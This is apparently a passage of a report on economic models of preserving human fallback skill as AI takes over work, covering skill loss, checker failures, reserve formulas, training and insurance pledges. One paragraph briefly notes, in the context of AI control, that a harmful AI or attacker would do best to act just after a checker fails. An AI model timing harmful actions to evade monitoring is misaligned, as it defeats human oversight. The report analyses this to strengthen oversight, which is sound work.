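Although this organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error, its cheapest policy is still to let the skill go, because failures are uncommon. Over a long period that includes both normal operation and failures, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses 41.3 percent with the best checker and 23.0 percent with the weakest.

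A regulator who cares about those failures could instead set a minimum, such as catching half of all errors whenever the checker is down. In the illustration, this adds about 15 percent to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. A minimum also protects better against an attacker who can choose when to act, and who would do best to wait until the checker had just failed. Gan and Gan raise this possibility for AI control, in which people audit some of an AI's outputs in case it is trying to cause harm.

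The organisation can also accept more false alarms during a failure. If reviewers hold back 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent, detection with the best checker's staff rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill. This is a form of reduced service, since the good work they hold back has to wait.

All these percentages are model outputs, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the model's input values, including a loss of 15 percent of skill per period. Their proof that a better checker never increases investment in skill holds only under certain conditions, such as a false-alarm rate above 2.28 percent. If only an expert can interpret a tool's output, a better tool could make experts more valuable. The drop in unaided detection in the Polish colonoscopy study fits the model, but it may have other causes.

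### A reserve that lasts until new training counts

Staff who begin retraining when the checker fails will not be ready at once, so the organisation needs enough skill at the start to stay above its minimum until the training takes effect.

Suppose the minimum skill is 1 unit, staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and training first takes effect four periods after the failure. Before then, staff have to cover the decision at the moment of failure and the next three.

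| Periods since the failure | Starting with 1 unit | Starting with 1.372 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The required starting stock is 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372. In general, if a fraction *q* of skill survives each period, training takes *L* periods to count and the minimum is *K*\*, the organisation needs

*K* ≥ *K*\* / *q*^(*L* − 1).

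The reserve needed grows quickly with the training delay. If training took 11 periods to take effect, the organisation would need 2.87 units. Training already under way lowers the requirement. If trainees are due to add 0.2 units one period after the failure, a starting stock of 1.15 units is enough. Manual work during the failure may also maintain skills, which would lower the requirement further.

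The minimum comes from the detection model. Without a checker, staff need 8.31 units of skill to catch 90 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms. With the loss and delay in the table, they would have to start with 11.4 units, more than twice what the organisation keeps even with the weakest checker.

This calculation is more reliable than the illustration with three checkers because it needs only the minimum, the rate of loss and the delay, and does not depend on how the organisation weighs costs. The 10 percent and the four periods are still invented, and an owner would have to measure both.

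### Which workers stay in practice

Gan and Gan treat an organisation's skill as one stock. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask which workers a firm would keep in practice. They distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). A coding model might write excellent programs but be offline one day in ten.

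In their two-period model, a firm decides how much of a job to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output now but helps preserve skill for later. When the AI fails, output falls to what the worker can produce alone. Let α be the AI's output when it works, π its probability of failure, *s* the worker's skill on the same scale as α, and *h* the worker's involvement, between 0 and 1. Over one period, the worker's skill changes by

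(1 − π) × [*h*(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − *s*),

where φ sets the speed of learning and γ the speed of loss. Skill stays constant when *h* = γ / (φπ + γ). In one of the paper's examples, φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.3. At those rates, an AI that fails 45 percent of the time requires an involvement of 57 percent to maintain skill. If it fails only 5 percent of the time, the figure is 92 percent. This puts numbers on Bainbridge's irony that the most reliable automation may need the most training.

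If workers cannot change jobs, the firm keeps them in practice only so that they can take over when the AI is off. It concentrates on the least skilled, because they learn most from a given amount of practice and their wages rise least as they improve. The firm has less reason to provide this practice when the AI is more reliable, but a more capable AI makes no difference, because its capability does not help while it is off.

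If workers can change jobs, the firm has another motive to keep them in practice. Singh and colleagues assume that every firm pays the same wage for the same skill, so firms compete by offering jobs that build skill. Such jobs appeal most to workers just below the AI's level, whose future pay rises most with extra skill. The firm also loses the least output by involving these workers, because their output is close to the AI's. It may therefore keep its most skilled workers in practice and neglect the least skilled.

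Workers' freedom to leave can also reduce practice overall. If workers care little about building skill, each firm invests less in it than it would if they had to stay, because a rival may benefit. In one example, one of two identical firms ends up training its workers fully and earning 7.465 per worker, while the other trains nobody, draws on the same labour pool and earns 7.732. A plant owner might likewise count on hiring a neighbour's experienced operators in an emergency, but if both plants use the same AI, it may fail at both at once, and the neighbour will need those operators.

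These results are theoretical, and the paper has no data on which workers firms actually keep in practice. The shift towards the most skilled workers holds only under certain conditions on wages and on how readily workers move. The paper is most useful as a warning that the people it is profitable for a firm to keep in practice may not be the ones it would need in a failure.

### Whether insurance can reveal preserved skill

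Clients cannot easily tell whether a firm has kept its human skill. If an AI writes all the firm's reports, a good report does not show that anyone there could have caught a bad one. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) considers whether a firm could show that it has kept this skill by promising to pay damages.

In Bauer's model, a firm pledges a fixed sum for each AI error that it fails to correct and the client can prove. A firm that has kept its skill corrects more errors and expects to pay less often. A suitable pledge can therefore be worthwhile for a skilled firm and too expensive for an unskilled one that wants to look skilled.

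In Bauer's scenario, an AI fails on 25 percent of jobs, and clients can prove 60 percent of the uncorrected failures. The skilled firm corrects 83.8 percent of failures and the unskilled one 17.3 percent. For every €100 pledged on a job, the skilled firm expects to pay about €2.40 (0.25 × 0.60 × 0.162 × €100) and the unskilled firm about €12.40.

Clients will believe a pledge only if the firm can pay it, so a small firm may need insurance. But if the insurer charges every firm the same premium, the insured part of the pledge costs skilled and unskilled firms the same and reveals nothing. An insurer that inspects training logs, drills and staffing can charge the unskilled firm more, which restores the difference. The range of job values over which one pledge can distinguish the two firms is proportional, at its widest, to

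*W* + (1 + λ)*qC*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *C* the insurer's capital, λ the insurer's mark-up, and *q* now the probability that an inspection reveals the firm's skill. In the scenario, *W* is 1.2, *C* is 1.8 and λ is 0.25. The expression equals 1.2 without inspections and 3.45 with perfect ones. If the insurer never inspects, extra insurance capital adds nothing to this range.

Insurance can therefore help reveal preserved skill, but only if the insurer checks for it. An inspector could examine records of drills, such as the proposed 72 hours without AI. In Bauer's model, however, an insurer acting alone chooses not to inspect, because inspections cost money and, where the insurer charges a whole profession one rate, end the profit it makes by overcharging skilled firms. Clients or regulators would have to demand inspections. The values in the scenario are not estimates, and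 even under favourable conditions the model also allows an outcome in which no firm offers a pledge.

### An unprecedented task starts at zero

None of these papers models a task that no person has ever performed, and Gan and Gan explicitly exclude errors that humans cannot evaluate. The rest of this section is this report's own reasoning from their equations.

On an unprecedented task, trained skill *K* starts at zero. Losing 10 percent of nothing leaves nothing, so the reserve formula can say how much skill is missing but not how to get it. All of it has to come from new training. If training adds *u* units each period and staff lose 10 percent, the stock after *n* additions is

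*K* = 10*u*(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

With *u* = 0.2, reaching the reserve of 1.372 takes 11 additions. If the first addition counts four periods after training begins, the reserve is ready after 14 periods. If *u* is 0.137 or less, the stock never reaches that level. The owner must therefore train people before relying on them, and have another fallback until they are ready.

The training also requires a teacher or, as with Apollo, a valid simulator. If an owner has neither, *u* is zero and the stock stays at zero however many hours the staff train.

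The models also include no limit on human skill. Suppose training can produce at most 1.2 units of skill and the task requires 1. A fully trained crew can do the task today, but after two periods without practice they have only 0.97 units. They could never reach the reserve of 1.372 units, so they would have to train continuously, adding 0.12 units a period to stay at 1.2. If the task requires more than 1.2 units, no human crew could do it to that standard.

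Singh and colleagues' model fails in a different way. They assume that workers start with enough skill to stay above zero even without practice. In one of their examples, this means at least 31 percent of the AI's initial output. Setting *s* to zero anyway would give implausible results. Complete beginners would learn fastest, because learning is proportional to the gap between the worker and the AI. With enough involvement and time, they would approach the AI's level, however superhuman it was. Replacing α with a human limit in the learning term would fix this, if the owner could estimate that limit.

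Bauer's pledge works only if firms differ in how often they can correct the AI's failures. If no firm can correct them, all firms expect to pay the same damages, so a pledge cannot show which one has more skill. Bauer derives a similar result for machines that improve until human skill adds little. For a firm without insurance, cutting the difference in correction rates to a tenth of its size makes the smallest job on which a pledge can work ten times as large. If the rates are equal, a pledge cannot work on a job of any size.

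### Checking, stopping or a reduced service instead

The equations become more useful if "skill" means something people can do. A plant's owner might need staff who can check the AI's results, stop it safely or run the plant at lower output.

| Skill people need | Detection equation | Reserve formula | Singh and colleagues' model | Bauer's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Applies if someone can judge the test cases | Applies | Only the skill equation, because checking produces no output while the AI is off | Can cover errors that staff should have caught |
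| Stopping | Covers the decision to stop, not the time it takes | Applies if the measure of skill fades at a steady rate | Only the skill equation, because a stopped system produces no output | Can cover damage, but not lost service |
| Running a reduced service | Does not measure output | Applies to practised skill | Applies with a different source of practice | Can cover a promised minimum service |

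People may start with some skill at checking. Amateur Go players, for example, can learn to spot the rings that KataGo misses. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among verified work and testing staff with and without the checker. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too imprecise to detect one period's loss of skill. The owner would need larger tests or longer intervals between them.

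Test cases for an unprecedented task also need to be judged by something other than the AI. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, and in other fields the eventual outcome may show which answer was right. If the AI is the only judge, the test measures how often people agree with it, including when it is wrong.

When the task is to stop a system, a false alarm is an unnecessary shutdown, like the abort Mission Control called in its last simulation before Apollo 11. The detection equation can measure how well people recognise the need to stop. Gan and Gan acknowledge that it does not measure how long people take, so an owner also needs timed drills.

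The success rate in those drills could serve as the measure of skill, but it cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose crews must succeed in 90 percent of drills and their success rate falls by a tenth each period. With a four-period delay, the reserve formula gives a required starting rate of 123 percent. Even a crew that starts at 100 percent would fall to 81 percent after two periods, so it would need a refresher every period. Real success rates may not fall by a constant fraction, so the owner should measure the decline before setting a schedule.

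Singh and colleagues' model suits a reduced service better, because output during a failure depends on what the operators can do. In that case, what the older method can produce limits their learning, rather than what the AI can produce. Operators learn little about the older method by watching the AI, so they have to practice when it is off. One version of the model's learning term depends only on failures, and an owner could add scheduled manual operation to it. If the AI fails 1 percent of the time and the operators run the plant by hand for another 4 percent, they get five times as much practice as from failures alone.

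The model also counts any output as useful, however small. If a service is useless below a certain level of output, the reserve formula should use that level as the minimum.

A firm could then pledge to provide that minimum service, for example half the normal output within a day of the AI's failure. Clients could check whether the firm kept this pledge more easily than they could check the quality of an AI-written report. Firms whose staff still practised the older method would expect to pay for a broken pledge less often than other firms, so the pledge could again distinguish between them.
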